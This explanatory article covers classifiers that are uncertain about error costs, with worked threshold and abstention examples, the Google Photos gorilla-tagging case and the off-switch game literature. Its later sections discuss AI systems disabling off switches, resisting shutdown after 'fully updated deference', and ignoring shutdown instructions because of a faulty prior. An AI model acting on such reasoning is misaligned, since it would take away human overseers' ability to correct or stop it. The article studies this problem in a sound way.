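# Learning algorithms that are uncertain about the loss function: abstaining, and asking experts about costs

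## The loss function a classifier is given, and why it may be wrong

In machine learning, a loss function assigns a number to each possible output, given the truth, with higher numbers for worse outputs. Most learning algorithms minimise a single loss function that their designers fixed before training began. A smaller body of work treats the loss function as partly unknown. Its algorithms keep a range or a probability distribution of possible losses, give no answer when the stakes are unclear, and ask people which errors are worse. The idea draws on statistical decision theory, on cost-sensitive learning (which assigns different losses to different mistakes), and on research into AI systems that serve goals their users have not fully stated.

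Classification is the simplest setting. A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph or a set of test results, and assigns it to one of a fixed list of classes. Most modern classifiers first compute a probability for each class. The posterior probability of class i is its probability given the input x, written P(i | x). Probabilities are calibrated when they match observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the predictions made with 70% probability turn out to be true.

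### From probabilities to a label

A probability is not yet a label. Getting from one to the other takes some account of what mistakes cost, and for a fixed list of labels a table can hold all of it. This table, the cost matrix, has a row for every true class and a column for every predicted class. The entry C(i, j) is the loss from predicting j when the truth is i. The expected loss of predicting j is then

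R(j | x) = Σᵢ P(i | x) · C(i, j)

and the best choice is the label with the smallest R.

With two classes the rule shrinks to a threshold. Let p be the posterior probability of the positive class, C_FP the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative, and let correct labels cost nothing. Predicting "positive" is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected loss is (1 − p) · C_FP. Predicting "negative" has expected loss p · C_FN. "Positive" is at least as good when (1 − p) · C_FP ≤ p · C_FN, and solving for p gives

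p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If the two errors have equal costs, the threshold is 0.5. If a missed case is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold drops to 0.1. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so nobody has to express them in money or any other unit. If correct labels also have costs, the same formula applies once the cost of a true negative is subtracted from C_FP and the cost of a true positive from C_FN.

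With three or more classes the rule can behave oddly. Here is a cost matrix for a photo-tagging app, with invented numbers:

| Truth | Tag "person" | Tag "dog" | Tag "gorilla" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Dog | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Gorilla | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the classifier gives an image a 95% chance of showing a gorilla, 4% a person and 1% a dog. The tag "gorilla" has an expected loss of 40.01, almost all of it from the 4% chance of a person. The expected loss is 1.92 for "person" and 1.75 for "dog". A classifier that minimizes expected loss therefore picks "dog", which has only a 1% chance of being right. This is a good reason to give the classifier the option of not tagging the image.

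### What standard training leaves out

In ordinary training, engineers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy, the share of labels it gets right, rather than with such a table. Maximising accuracy is the same as minimising the average cost under a matrix with zeros for correct labels and ones for incorrect labels. Under this matrix, the expected loss of label j is 1 − P(j | x), so the rule reduces to picking the most probable label.

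Accuracy moves in jumps as a model's parameters change, which makes it hard to optimise directly. Training algorithms therefore normally minimise a smoother quantity, cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true class. If a model sees a photo of a person and gives 60% to "person" and 40% to "gorilla", its loss is −ln 0.6, about 0.51. The loss would be the same if the 40% had gone to "statue", because cross-entropy depends only on the probability given to the true class.

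Cross-entropy is a sensible loss for learning probabilities. Its expected value is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the true posterior, and anyone who has the true posterior can apply any cost matrix afterwards. In practice the probabilities are approximate, and training allocates the model's limited capacity without regard to which confusions do harm. The software then usually outputs the most probable label by default. Engineers can give more weight to some training examples to account for harm during training, or move the thresholds to change which label is output, but somebody has to supply the costs first.

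A table of losses for n labels needs n² entries, or n² − n if correct labels have zero loss. Ten labels then need 90 entries, a thousand need 999,000, and twenty thousand need just under 400 million. Nobody fills in a table that large by hand. The obvious shortcut is to assign one loss to a whole group of errors, such as every confusion of a person with an animal, but an error in Google's photo app shows what this would miss.

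### The Google Photos case

Google released Photos as a stand-alone app in May 2015, with software that automatically grouped and tagged users' pictures. Within a couple of months, Jacky Alciné, a Brooklyn programmer, tweeted a screenshot showing that the app had labelled pictures of him and a friend, who are both Black, as "Gorillas", according to CBS News' *Google apologizes for mis-tagging photos of African Americans*. Yonatan Zunger, Google's chief architect of social products, replied about two hours later. He called the error "high on my list of bugs you 'never' want to see happen", the BBC's *Google apologises for Photos app's racist blunder* reported. Zunger could immediately tell that this mistake was worse than most, but there is no sign that the training procedure ranked mistakes by severity.

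Zunger also said that the app had labelled people of all races as dogs, according to ANSA's *Google apologises for tagging black people as 'gorillas'* (2015). A matrix that assigned the same loss to every confusion of a person with an animal would wrongly treat that error as equivalent to labelling Black people as gorillas. The gorilla label "echoes centuries of racist tropes", as The New York Times put it in *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (2023).

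Two former Google employees told The New York Times that the app made the mistake because the company had put too few photos of Black people into the training collection. They added that Google missed the problem before launch because it had asked too few employees to try the feature. Missing data of this kind makes the classifier's probabilities wrong, and the remedy is more representative data. Treating all errors as equally bad is a separate fault, and correcting it alone might not have prevented the mistake. The app's confidence in its tags for Alciné's pictures is not public. If a false "gorilla" tag is 1,000 times as bad as a missed gorilla, the two-class threshold for applying the tag is about 99.9%. That threshold would have blocked a tag at 99% confidence but allowed one at 99.95%.

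WIRED's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018) reports that Google removed "gorilla" from searches and image tags after the 2015 incident. A Google spokesperson confirmed this and said the company was also blocking "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey". When WIRED's reporters searched a collection of 40,000 images that included many animals, the app found pandas and poodles but returned nothing for the four blocked words. Searches for "baboon", "gibbon", "marmoset" and "orangutan" still worked.

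By 2023, more kinds of primate were missing from Google Photos search results. When The New York Times searched a collection of 44 images, the app returned no gorillas, chimpanzees, baboons, orangutans or monkeys, although the collection had pictures of all of them. The only primates it could find were lemurs. A Google spokesman, Michael Marconi, confirmed that the company was preventing the app from labelling anything as a monkey or ape. Apple's photo app behaved similarly, and Apple declined to comment.

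That appears to be the latest direct test, and it is unclear whether the block is still in place in late 2026. Shah (2026), in *Google Photos users frustrated by new Gemini AI search feature*, reported complaints that the app's newer search, built on Google's Gemini model, often struggles to find a picture of a monkey at the zoo. A block would lead to such complaints, but so would a search feature that works badly, and users also complained about the search's other results.

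### Why removing a label is a patch

Marconi explained the block by saying that the benefit "does not outweigh the risk of harm". Margaret Mitchell, a co-founder of Google's Ethical AI group who has since left the company, supported removing the label "at least for a while" and asked how often anyone needs to label a gorilla. Both weighed the label's benefit against its potential harm, and on the facts of 2015 their reasoning is hard to fault. But people made this decision once, for the whole label, and the software applies it to every image, regardless of how likely the image is to show a gorilla.

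Banning a tag is equivalent to setting C_FP to infinity in the threshold. Any finite cost would still allow the tag on a sufficiently clear picture. Under the invented matrix above, "gorilla" becomes the best tag once the probability that the image shows a person falls below about one in a thousand, with the remaining probability on "gorilla". Good photographs of apes might well meet that standard. When WIRED uploaded 20 pictures of chimpanzees and gorillas from two ape charities, only searches for words like "forest", "jungle" and "zoo" returned any of them.

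Banning words also doesn't block everything they cover. In 2018 users could still find capuchin and colobus monkeys if they left out the word "monkey". If engineers only remove a class from the list, an image that scored highest on that class gets its second-highest label instead, and "orangutan" was still available in 2018. The same thing happens with other sensitive words. Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (2026) describes a user whose searches for "cannabis" and "marijuana" failed, while "hemp" brought up the pictures.

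The patch also doesn't carry over to the next product. Years after the 2015 incident, Google's Nest home-security camera mistook some Black people for animals during internal testing, a person familiar with the matter told The New York Times. Google fixed the fault before release, but it had to find the fault first, because deleting a word from one app's vocabulary doesn't record why the error was so bad or which other errors resemble it.

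### Russell's proposal

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed a different remedy in his book *Human Compatible* (2019, pages 59 to 61). He suggested that a labelling algorithm should take account of its own uncertainty about how bad different errors are, by sometimes asking the designer which of two errors is worse and by declining to label some images.

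During development of a photo app, for example, the algorithm might detect that it sometimes confuses people with gorillas and that its range of possible costs for that pair is very wide. It would then ask the designer whether tagging a person as a gorilla is worse than the reverse. The question alerts the designer to the danger before a user encounters it, and any designer can answer it in a second. The answer changes how the app treats every later image that could plausibly show either a person or a gorilla. Until the designer answers, the app leaves those images untagged. It still tags clear pictures of gorillas, which Google's block prevents.

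The book's passage argues for the proposal as a design principle but does not test it. An algorithm that starts out certain that all confusions between classes cost about the same will never ask about costs, so somebody must give it a starting range that includes very large ones. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, lists how to formulate this initial uncertainty among the key open questions. The proposal also does little for a classifier that is confidently wrong. If the app had given Alciné's picture a negligible chance of showing a person, it would neither have asked about costs nor declined to label the picture.

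Russell more broadly criticises what *If We Succeed* calls the "standard model" of AI, in which people define an objective and the machine optimises it. Statisticians who minimise an expected loss and control theorists who minimise a cost function work in the same way. In the 1980s, Russell writes, AI researchers accepted that a system must be uncertain about the state of the world and the effects of its actions, but they still assumed perfect knowledge of the objective. That assumption may be fair for puzzles and games, but not for recommending a medical treatment, because the preferences of patients, families, doctors and insurers differ from case to case and nobody knows them at the start. Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* restates the alternative from *Human Compatible* as three principles: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it is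 initially uncertain what those are, and human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them. Russell concedes that when no further evidence about the objective can arrive, a system may as well average over the possible objectives and treat the result as fixed.

How much of this applies to a classifier depends on whether people use it for perception or for decision. For perception, accurate probabilities are enough, and a report of a 94% chance of a gorilla doesn't depend on a loss function. A decision needs a loss function, because the same 94% can justify different actions. A ranger counting gorillas with a trail camera is barely harmed by a false alarm and should accept the label, but a family photo app should perhaps withhold it. Tagging someone's picture is a decision, even though engineers usually treat image labelling as perception.

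WIRED reported that while Google Photos was blocking the word "gorilla", Google allowed some of its other public machine-learning systems to detect gorillas. In 2023, Google Lens, which searches the web from a photo, would not name a gorilla but returned pictures of other gorillas as visual matches. Google evidently had the information and decided product by product how to use it.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

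A classifier may lack a good answer because the label is uncertain or because the costs of errors are, and the two problems need different remedies. Suppose a blurred photo has a 55% chance of showing a dog and a 45% chance of showing a fox, and the album's owner minds either mistake equally. The costs are known and only the label is uncertain, so a sharper picture would resolve the uncertainty. Asking the owner which error is worse would not help.

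Suppose a calibrated model gives a patient a 20% chance of pneumonia, and a doctor must decide whether to order an X-ray. If missing a case is three times as bad as an unnecessary X-ray, an X-ray is warranted only when the chance is above 25%, so the patient goes home. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold drops to 10% and the patient gets the X-ray. The 20% is accurate and may be the best estimate anyone can make from the symptoms, but the decision also depends on this ratio, which can't be learned from more patient records of the same kind. It has to come from someone who knows what a missed pneumonia does to people.

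A third failure can produce the same output. Suppose a doctor does supply the cost ratio of nine to one, but the software still reports the more probable class, "no pneumonia", when the probability of pneumonia is 20%. The probability is right, but the software doesn't use the cost ratio to choose which class to report.

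## When uncertainty about costs should change a decision

Suppose the doctor in the pneumonia example does not know whether a missed case costs three times or nine times as much as an unnecessary X-ray, and considers the two equally likely. If the doctor must decide now and can learn nothing more, the best decision is the same as if a missed case were known to cost six times as much, the average of the two. The same is true of any classifier that minimises expected loss. Uncertainty about costs matters when the system can ask about them or pass the case to someone who knows them, or when its designers want protection against the worst case.

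### The averaging result

The expected loss R(j | x) is a sum of costs weighted by the posterior probabilities, so it is linear in the costs. If the matrix is uncertain, averaging over the label and the matrix together gives

E[R(j | x)] = Σᵢ P(i | x) · E[C(i, j)]

The right-hand side is the expected loss under a single matrix of mean costs. A classifier with a distribution over matrices therefore picks the same label as one that is certain of the mean matrix. The derivation assumes that, for a given input, the costs are independent of the label. If they are not, E[C(i, j)] has to be the mean cost among cases of class i that look like x, but the decision still depends only on mean costs.

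*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes the same result as well known for agents that act over time, which maximise a reward function instead of minimising a loss function. If such an agent can't learn more about its reward function, replacing a distribution over reward functions with their mean doesn't change its behaviour. Russell notes that this replacement is invalid when more evidence about the true objective can arrive.

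When the doctor knows the costs, only their ratio matters, but averaging over uncertain costs requires a common unit. Suppose an unnecessary X-ray always costs 1 and a missed case is equally likely to cost 3 or 9. The mean cost of a missed case is then 6, and the threshold for an X-ray is a 1/7 chance of pneumonia, about 14%. If instead a missed case always costs 1 and an unnecessary X-ray is equally likely to cost 1/3 or 1/9, the mean cost of an unnecessary X-ray is 2/9 and the threshold is 2/11, about 18%. The possible ratios are the same, but a patient with a 16% chance of pneumonia gets an X-ray only in the first version. Whoever supplies the distribution therefore has to say which cost is uncertain.

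### What an answer is worth

Suppose a false positive on a screening test costs 1, and a false negative costs either 1 or 19 with equal probability, for a mean of 10. If a case has probability p = 0.2 of being positive, the label "positive" has an expected loss of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 and "negative" has an expected loss of 0.2 × 10 = 2, so "positive" is the better label.

Now suppose someone reveals the true cost of a false negative before the classifier decides. If it is 19, "negative" would cost 3.8 on average, so the classifier stays with "positive" and its expected loss is 0.8. If it is 1, "negative" costs only 0.2 on average, so the classifier switches. The expected loss with this information is the average of 0.8 and 0.2, which is 0.5. The value of information, meaning the expected fall in loss from learning the true cost before deciding, is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. A cost query, which asks a person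 how bad an error is, is worthwhile if it costs less than 0.3.

At p = 0.03, the answer has no value because it would not change the decision. "Negative" has an expected loss of 0.03 or 0.57, depending on the true cost, and both are below the 0.97 for "positive". The table gives the same calculation for other probabilities.

| p | Best label without asking | Expected loss without asking | Expected loss after an answer | Value of the answer |
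|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | Negative | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.07 | Negative | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.09 | Negative | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.20 | Positive | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.40 | Positive | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.60 | Positive | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |

An answer has value only if it could change the label, which here requires a probability between 0.05 and 0.5, the thresholds for the two possible costs. Its value peaks at about 0.41 when p is 1/11, where the mean costs make the two labels equally good. If a false negative cost 9 or 11 instead, the mean would still be 10, but the thresholds would be 0.1 and about 0.083, and an answer at p = 0.2 would have no value. A classifier that can't ask should choose the same labels for both pairs of costs.

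One answer can also serve many cases. If a question has a cost of 5, that is far more than the answer saves on a single case at p = 0.2, but the total saving exceeds 5 from the seventeenth such case on and reaches 300 over a thousand cases. The algorithm should therefore ask early and include future cases when it weighs the cost of asking. This works only if the same answer holds for all of them. A hospital's policy on missed pneumonias might, but one patient's attitude to risk is weak evidence of the next patient's.

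Now suppose the person names the wrong one of the two costs with probability ε. At p = 0.2, the value of the answer falls from 0.3 to 0.3 − 1.8ε, which is zero when one answer in six is wrong. If errors are more frequent than that, the classifier should label the case "positive" whatever the person replies.

The value of an answer never drops below zero, because the decision maker can still do what it would have done without it. The statistician I. J. Good proved a general version of this in 1967. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) sketches the proof, which assumes that the information is free, that the decision maker maximises expected utility, and that it is certain that it will update its probabilities by Bayes' rule. Neth doubts that real systems can be certain of this, since exact updating is computationally intractable. Any chance of updating wrongly makes it rational to refuse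 free information in some situation.

### Abstaining, handing over and guarding against the worst

In Russell's proposal, the photo app leaves images untagged while it is very unsure how bad an error would be. The averaging result limits when this makes sense. Suppose abstaining, which means giving no label, has a fixed cost of 0.6. At p = 0.2 the classifier should abstain, because the lowest expected cost of giving a label is 0.8. It should also abstain if a false negative is certain to cost 10. When the cost of abstaining is fixed, only the mean costs of errors matter, so a wider range around the same mean doesn't change the decision. An app that withholds a "gorilla" tag because an error might cost 1,000 may well be right, since that possibility raises the mean cost.

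Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, notes that designers can score an abstention with either a set penalty or the utility of the decision made by the person or larger model that takes over. With the second method, the spread of possible costs matters. Suppose the classifier defers a case at p = 0.2 to a person who sees the same probability but knows the true cost, and deferring adds 0.1 to the loss. The expected loss is 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, compared with 0.8 without deferring. But if a false negative costs either 9 or 11, the person will choose "positive" at either cost, so deferring only adds 0.1. If the person also judges the case better than the classifier, deferring reduces the expected loss further, but that gain comes from uncertainty about the label.

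The spread also matters to a decision maker who guards against the worst cost in the range. At p = 0.07, under the mean costs, "negative" has an expected loss of 0.70 and "positive" has 0.93, so a classifier that averages predicts "negative". If a false negative costs 19, the highest value in the range, the expected loss of "negative" rises to 1.33, so a cautious classifier predicts "positive". This rule lowers the threshold for predicting "positive" from 1/11 to 1/20. It can also justify abstaining. If abstaining has a fixed cost of 0.8, the averaging classifier still predicts "negative", but the cautious one abstains because 0.8 is less than the 0.93 it expects to lose by predicting "positive".

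Simeone derives worst-case rules from an agent's attitude to risk. An agent that maximises average utility needs only the posterior probabilities. An agent that wants the highest utility it can reach with, say, 95% probability can choose the action with the best worst case over a set of plausible states of the world. If the set is well chosen, that action is also optimal for the agent's original goal. The states in Simeone's notes are facts about the world, but an unknown cost can be part of the state. Minimax classifiers apply a similar worst-case rule across a range of cost matrices.

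A worst-case rule is sensible only if its range of possible costs is sensible. Including a cost of 1,000 for a false negative lowers the threshold to about 0.1%, however unlikely that cost is. Good's theorem also doesn't cover such rules. Neth points out that agents that give extra weight to bad outcomes, or that work with a range of probabilities, sometimes prefer to avoid free information, partly because it might mislead them.

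### The off-switch game

The off-switch game applies the same reasoning to a machine that can prevent a person from stopping it. It is a small assistance game, a model in which a machine must serve a person's reward function, which only the person knows. A robot is considering an action that has utility U for a human, where utility is negative loss. The human knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution for it. The robot can act at once, which yields U, switch itself off, which yields 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

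If the robot decides alone, the best it can expect is the larger of E[U] and 0. A human who never errs permits the action exactly when U is at least 0, so waiting yields E[max(U, 0)]. The gain from deferring is therefore

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is never negative, and that it is positive whenever the robot assigns some probability to both U > 0 and U < 0. They compare this to the value of information, since the human's choice reveals the sign of U. The result depends on the human's choice carrying information about U. If the robot models the off switch as a random event, such as a lightning strike, waiting never beats the better of acting and stopping.

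Neth illustrates the gain from asking with an example from Russell's *Human Compatible*. Rob, a software assistant, can book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob's distribution for her utility is uniform between −40 and 60, so booking at once is worth 10. If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice approves, with an average utility of 30, and otherwise nothing happens. Asking is therefore worth 18, a gain of 8. In a variant, the distribution is uniform between −10 and 90, so Rob is already 90% sure that Alice wants the hotel. Booking at once is then worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5, a gain of only 0.5.

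### When the human errs

That small gain disappears if Alice's answers are slightly unreliable. If she gives the wrong answer with probability ε, asking in the second example is worth 40.5 − 41ε, which Neth finds falls below 40 once ε exceeds about 1.2%. The robot in the first example is less confident, so asking remains worthwhile at a much higher error rate. It is worth 18 − 26ε, which stays above 10 until nearly 31% of her answers are wrong.

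Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, give a general condition for when deferring beats acting, which covers any beliefs the robot may have and error rates that differ between good and bad actions. Rearranged, the condition is that the expected harm from bad actions the human stops is larger than the expected benefit from good actions the human stops by mistake. In the second hotel example, a correct refusal saves 5 on average, while a mistaken one forfeits 45.

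Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a formula for the case in which the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Let π(U) be the probability that the human lets the action go ahead, and π′(U) its slope. The gain from deferring is then

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(the human overrides the robot's best guess)

The gain grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the human's choices follow U. The subtracted amount is what the robot would expect to lose if the overrides were random. In their example of when deferring is wrong, a self-driving car is taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car's task is clear and the toddler's judgement is poor, so the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a related result by Milli and colleagues, in which a machine that infers an imperfect human's preferences can serve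 that person better than one that follows orders literally.

Designers can't fix this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues computed the value of the game when the robot's uncertainty differs from what the evidence supports. Exaggerating the uncertainty gave the robot a stronger incentive to wait but reduced the value it produced. That value fell more sharply when the robot had more actions to choose from.

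Neth distinguishes deferring to Alice, which binds Rob to her decision, from learning her answer, which leaves Rob free to choose. At an error rate of 2%, deferring is worth slightly less than 40, while learning the answer is worth exactly 40, because Rob would book the hotel whatever Alice said. Good's theorem covers learning but not deferring. Likewise, a cost query leaves the classifier free to choose, so apart from the penalty for asking, it can't raise expected loss, whereas handing the whole case to an unreliable person can.

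### The signalling-game version

In the original game, the robot starts with a belief about U that comes from nowhere in particular. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, add the step in which the robot learns it. The human first sends a message containing choices between pairs of options, such as which of two risotto recipes tastes better. The robot fits a Gaussian process, a probabilistic model of an unknown function, to those choices. It then considers a new recipe and can make it, stay with the old one or defer. The human makes more mistakes when two recipes are close in quality. The results fall into four cases:

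| | Human never errs | Human sometimes errs |
|---|---|---|
| Robot is certain of the human's utility | Deferring is at least as good as the alternatives | Deferring is never best |
| Robot is uncertain | Deferring is always best | Deferring is best if the expected gain outweighs the expected errors |

If sending a message carries a penalty, a robot that is certain never defers, even to a human who never errs, because it would incur the penalty for an answer it already has. An uncertain robot defers only when the gain from deferring exceeds the penalty.

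Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations. In each, they drew a random utility function, generated 30 error-prone choices from it and had the robot estimate the function in four ways. A robot that kept only its single best estimate never deferred. The three methods that kept some measure of uncertainty did defer, and they led to similar decisions. The result for the single estimate follows from the proof, so the simulations mainly indicate that a rough measure of uncertainty is good enough. No real people took part, and the model assumes that the robot and the human share a prior (the distribution held before any evidence), which Benavoli and colleagues consider unlikely in real applications.

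A later signalling-game paper, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), adds an explicit shutdown command to the human's message. The command works as an emergency stop, and its utility does not depend on the task.

### When each side knows something the other doesn't

A classifier usually has more information about the image, and a person has more about the costs. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies this kind of split. In its example, a person wants to delete some files and knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant can't see the version, but it can see whether the deletion code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

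| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for permission, the person does best to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, and the average payoff is 1. The average rises to 7/4 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. The best policy therefore sometimes has the assistant act without asking, even though the person is perfectly rational and the assistant shares their goals.

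Garber and colleagues prove that one side can make every decision without loss if it knows everything the other side knows, or if the other side can report everything it has observed. With a classifier, a person can therefore either give the machine the costs and let it decide, or receive the machine's probabilities and make the decision. When neither condition holds, giving the human more information can, counterintuitively, make the assistant defer less often in the best joint policy.

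These proofs assume that feedback carries no penalty and that there is only one round. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* finds that small changes to either assumption, or to the assumption that the human is rational, can produce a machine that does not defer. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is an older name for assistance games, and a corrigible machine is one that accepts correction.) *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) assigns one penalty to the machine's asking and another to the human's overseeing. If the machine asks and the human simply trusts it, the pair incur the asking penalty. If the human steps in, they gain the value of the correction minus both penalties. In this model, a request reveals the type of situation to the human if the machine asks only in that type, but reveals nothing if the machine always asks.

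When there are several machines, one that waits for approval may be at a disadvantage if a rival can act first. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, studies whether machines still defer in that setting.

### The "fully updated deference" objection

In the off-switch game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. With another source, the incentive to defer can vanish. Suppose Rob could learn Alice's exact preferences from her old emails. In the first hotel example, this would be worth 18, as much as asking Alice if she never made mistakes. If 5% of her answers are wrong, asking is worth only 16.7, so Rob does better by reading the emails and acting alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that a robot might disable its off switch, learn what it needs from another source and then decide.

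Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* develops this into a general objection, starting from a case where uncertainty helps. An AI considers three utility functions equally likely and starts to act on one of them. When its programmers move towards the shutdown button, the AI infers that its guess was wrong and assigns 50% to each of the other two. If no compromise does well on both, and the programmers would do reasonably well on the true one, then shutting down is better than continuing to act on the average of the two.

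But the AI may instead be able to avoid being shut down, gather all the evidence it can and then optimise. If it can learn what the programmers want, this works better than handing control to them. By the averaging result, any uncertainty it can't resolve reduces to one fixed utility function. An AI that foresees this has a reason to resist shutdown now. According to Arbital, making human behaviour uninformative doesn't help, because the AI had a reason to defer only if human behaviour was a good guide to the true utility function.

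Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose organisation MIRI raised the objection, debated it in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). Russell replied that an AI that can still learn more will act cautiously, observe and ask permission. "Keep observing" is an action the AI can propose. Russell saw no problem with that action if it is guaranteed to be harmless, and if it isn't, the AI has a reason to let the human veto it. He added that an AI could become certain of a terrible objective only if its designers had given the true one a probability of zero.

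Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops exploring when it expects no further evidence to be worth gathering, which can happen while it is still uncertain. It can foresee this and protect itself in advance. He also expected that any learning rule we can currently write down would settle on an average far from what humans value. A perfect rule would produce an AI that nobody needs to stop, but not one that lets people correct a mistake in the rule. Astral Codex Ten concluded that the main question is whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that no evidence would correct.

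That seems right. If the true utility function is among the candidates and the AI interprets human behaviour correctly, a fully updated AI knows what people want, and its refusal to defer does them little harm by their own standards. The objection then shows that deference is temporary, as it is for a classifier that stops asking about costs once it has learned them. If the candidates or the interpretation are wrong, deference ends just when people need it. *Thoughts on "Human-Compatible"*, a review of Russell's book, finds that he partly addresses the problem of wrong candidates, but finds no answer to the case in which an AI works out everything a person would do, updates on it and then accepts no more corrections.

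### A prior that excludes the true costs

A classifier can have the same problem without an off switch. Suppose its prior allows a false negative to cost 1 or 19, but the true cost is 1,000. At p = 0.03 the classifier calculates that asking about the cost has no value, so it labels the case "negative" without asking. The true expected loss of that label is 30, against 0.97 for "positive". The classifier used the same faulty prior to estimate the value of asking, so it didn't ask the question that would have revealed the error. Even if someone volunteers the true cost, the classifier can't learn it through Bayes' rule, because its prior gives that cost a probability of zero.

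Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, constructs a game in which such an error defeats a shutdown instruction. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ to the human, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. A safe action is worth 1. In 10% of cases a programming error flips a sign, so the machine values the risky action at 2 + 52θ. It then prefers the risky action whatever θ is, so the human's instructions don't affect its choice. In the 5% of cases where the machine is faulty and θ is 1, the human loses 50. This lowers the average by 2.5, which the other cases can't offset because no outcome is worth more than 2.

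Giving the human a shutdown instruction doesn't help, because the faulty machine has no reason to obey it. If the programmers hard-code obedience to the instruction, the human can get an average of 0.9. But the protection fails again if the machine can take a route where the instruction is unavailable. Carey argues that safety should depend on a small module that people can verify, rather than on the entire prior being free of errors.

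Besides a prior, a machine needs a model of how people's choices relate to their preferences, and that model can also be wrong. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that the standard models are much simpler than real human behaviour, so a machine that relies on them may draw unsound conclusions about what people value. Neth makes a similar point about the off-switch game, which was appealing because designers would not have to write down the right reward function. Once humans can send misleading signals, whether the machine defers depends on its prior, which is presumably just as hard to get right.

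Assigning some probability to extreme costs is a partial remedy for a classifier. In the screening example, suppose the designer assigns 2% probability to a cost of 1,000 and splits the rest equally between costs of 1 and 19. The mean cost of a false negative rises from 10 to 29.8. At p = 0.03 the classifier still chooses "negative" if it can't ask, but the value of an answer rises from 0 to 0.58. If the designer instead assigns 5% to the extreme cost, the mean rises to 59.5 and the threshold falls below 2%, so the classifier labels the same case "positive" until someone tells it the true cost.

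## Classifiers that abstain

When abstaining has a fixed cost, a classifier can abstain on a case whenever that cost is lower than the expected loss of the best label. C. K. Chow derived this rule in 1957 and analysed the trade-off between errors and abstentions in 1970, according to *Active Learning for Binary Classification with Abstention* (Shekhar, Ghavamzadeh and Javidi, 2019). Later methods learn when to abstain instead of computing it, or replace the cost of abstaining with a limit on how often the classifier may abstain. Nearly all of them assume that the costs of errors are already known.

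### Chow's rule

Suppose every wrong label costs 1, a correct label costs nothing and abstaining costs d. The most probable label is wrong with probability 1 − maxᵢ P(i | x), which is also its expected loss. The classifier should abstain when this exceeds d, which means when

maxᵢ P(i | x) < 1 − d

Suppose three labels have posterior probabilities of 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15, and abstaining has a cost d of 0.3. The best label has an expected loss of 0.45, which is more than d, so the classifier should abstain. It should give a label only if the largest posterior is at least 0.7. If d were 0.5, it should choose the first label. Only the largest posterior matters, so both decisions would be the same if the posteriors were 0.55, 0.45 and 0.

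If a correct label costs w_c, an error w_e and an abstention w_r, the classifier should abstain when its chance of error exceeds (w_r − w_c) / (w_e − w_c). Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2018) give this ratio in *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown*.

When some errors are worse than others, the classifier should compare the cost of abstaining, d, with the smallest R(j | x), the expected loss under the full cost matrix. With two classes, if p is the probability of the positive class, it should predict "negative" when p ≤ d / C_FN, predict "positive" when p ≥ 1 − d / C_FP, and abstain in between. There are values of p in between only if d is less than C_FP · C_FN / (C_FP + C_FN), the highest expected loss the better label can have.

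In the pneumonia example, let an unnecessary X-ray cost 1 and an abstention 0.3. For a patient with a 4% chance of pneumonia, the classifier predicts "negative" if a missed case costs 3, but abstains if it costs 9. A classifier that considers the two costs equally likely uses their mean, 6, and predicts "negative".

The equal-cost version of the rule would not have protected the photo app. In the invented example, the classifier gave "gorilla" a probability of 95%, so the rule with d = 0.3 would apply the tag. With the full cost matrix and an abstention cost of 1, the classifier would leave the image untagged, because even the best tag has an expected loss of 1.75.

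### Coverage and error

The rule trades coverage, the share of cases the classifier labels, against errors on those cases. *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) defines risk as the average loss over the labelled cases, and describes the usual aim as the lowest risk at sufficient coverage, or the highest coverage at a target risk. Judging a classifier takes both numbers, since it can reach a very low error rate by labelling only the easiest cases.

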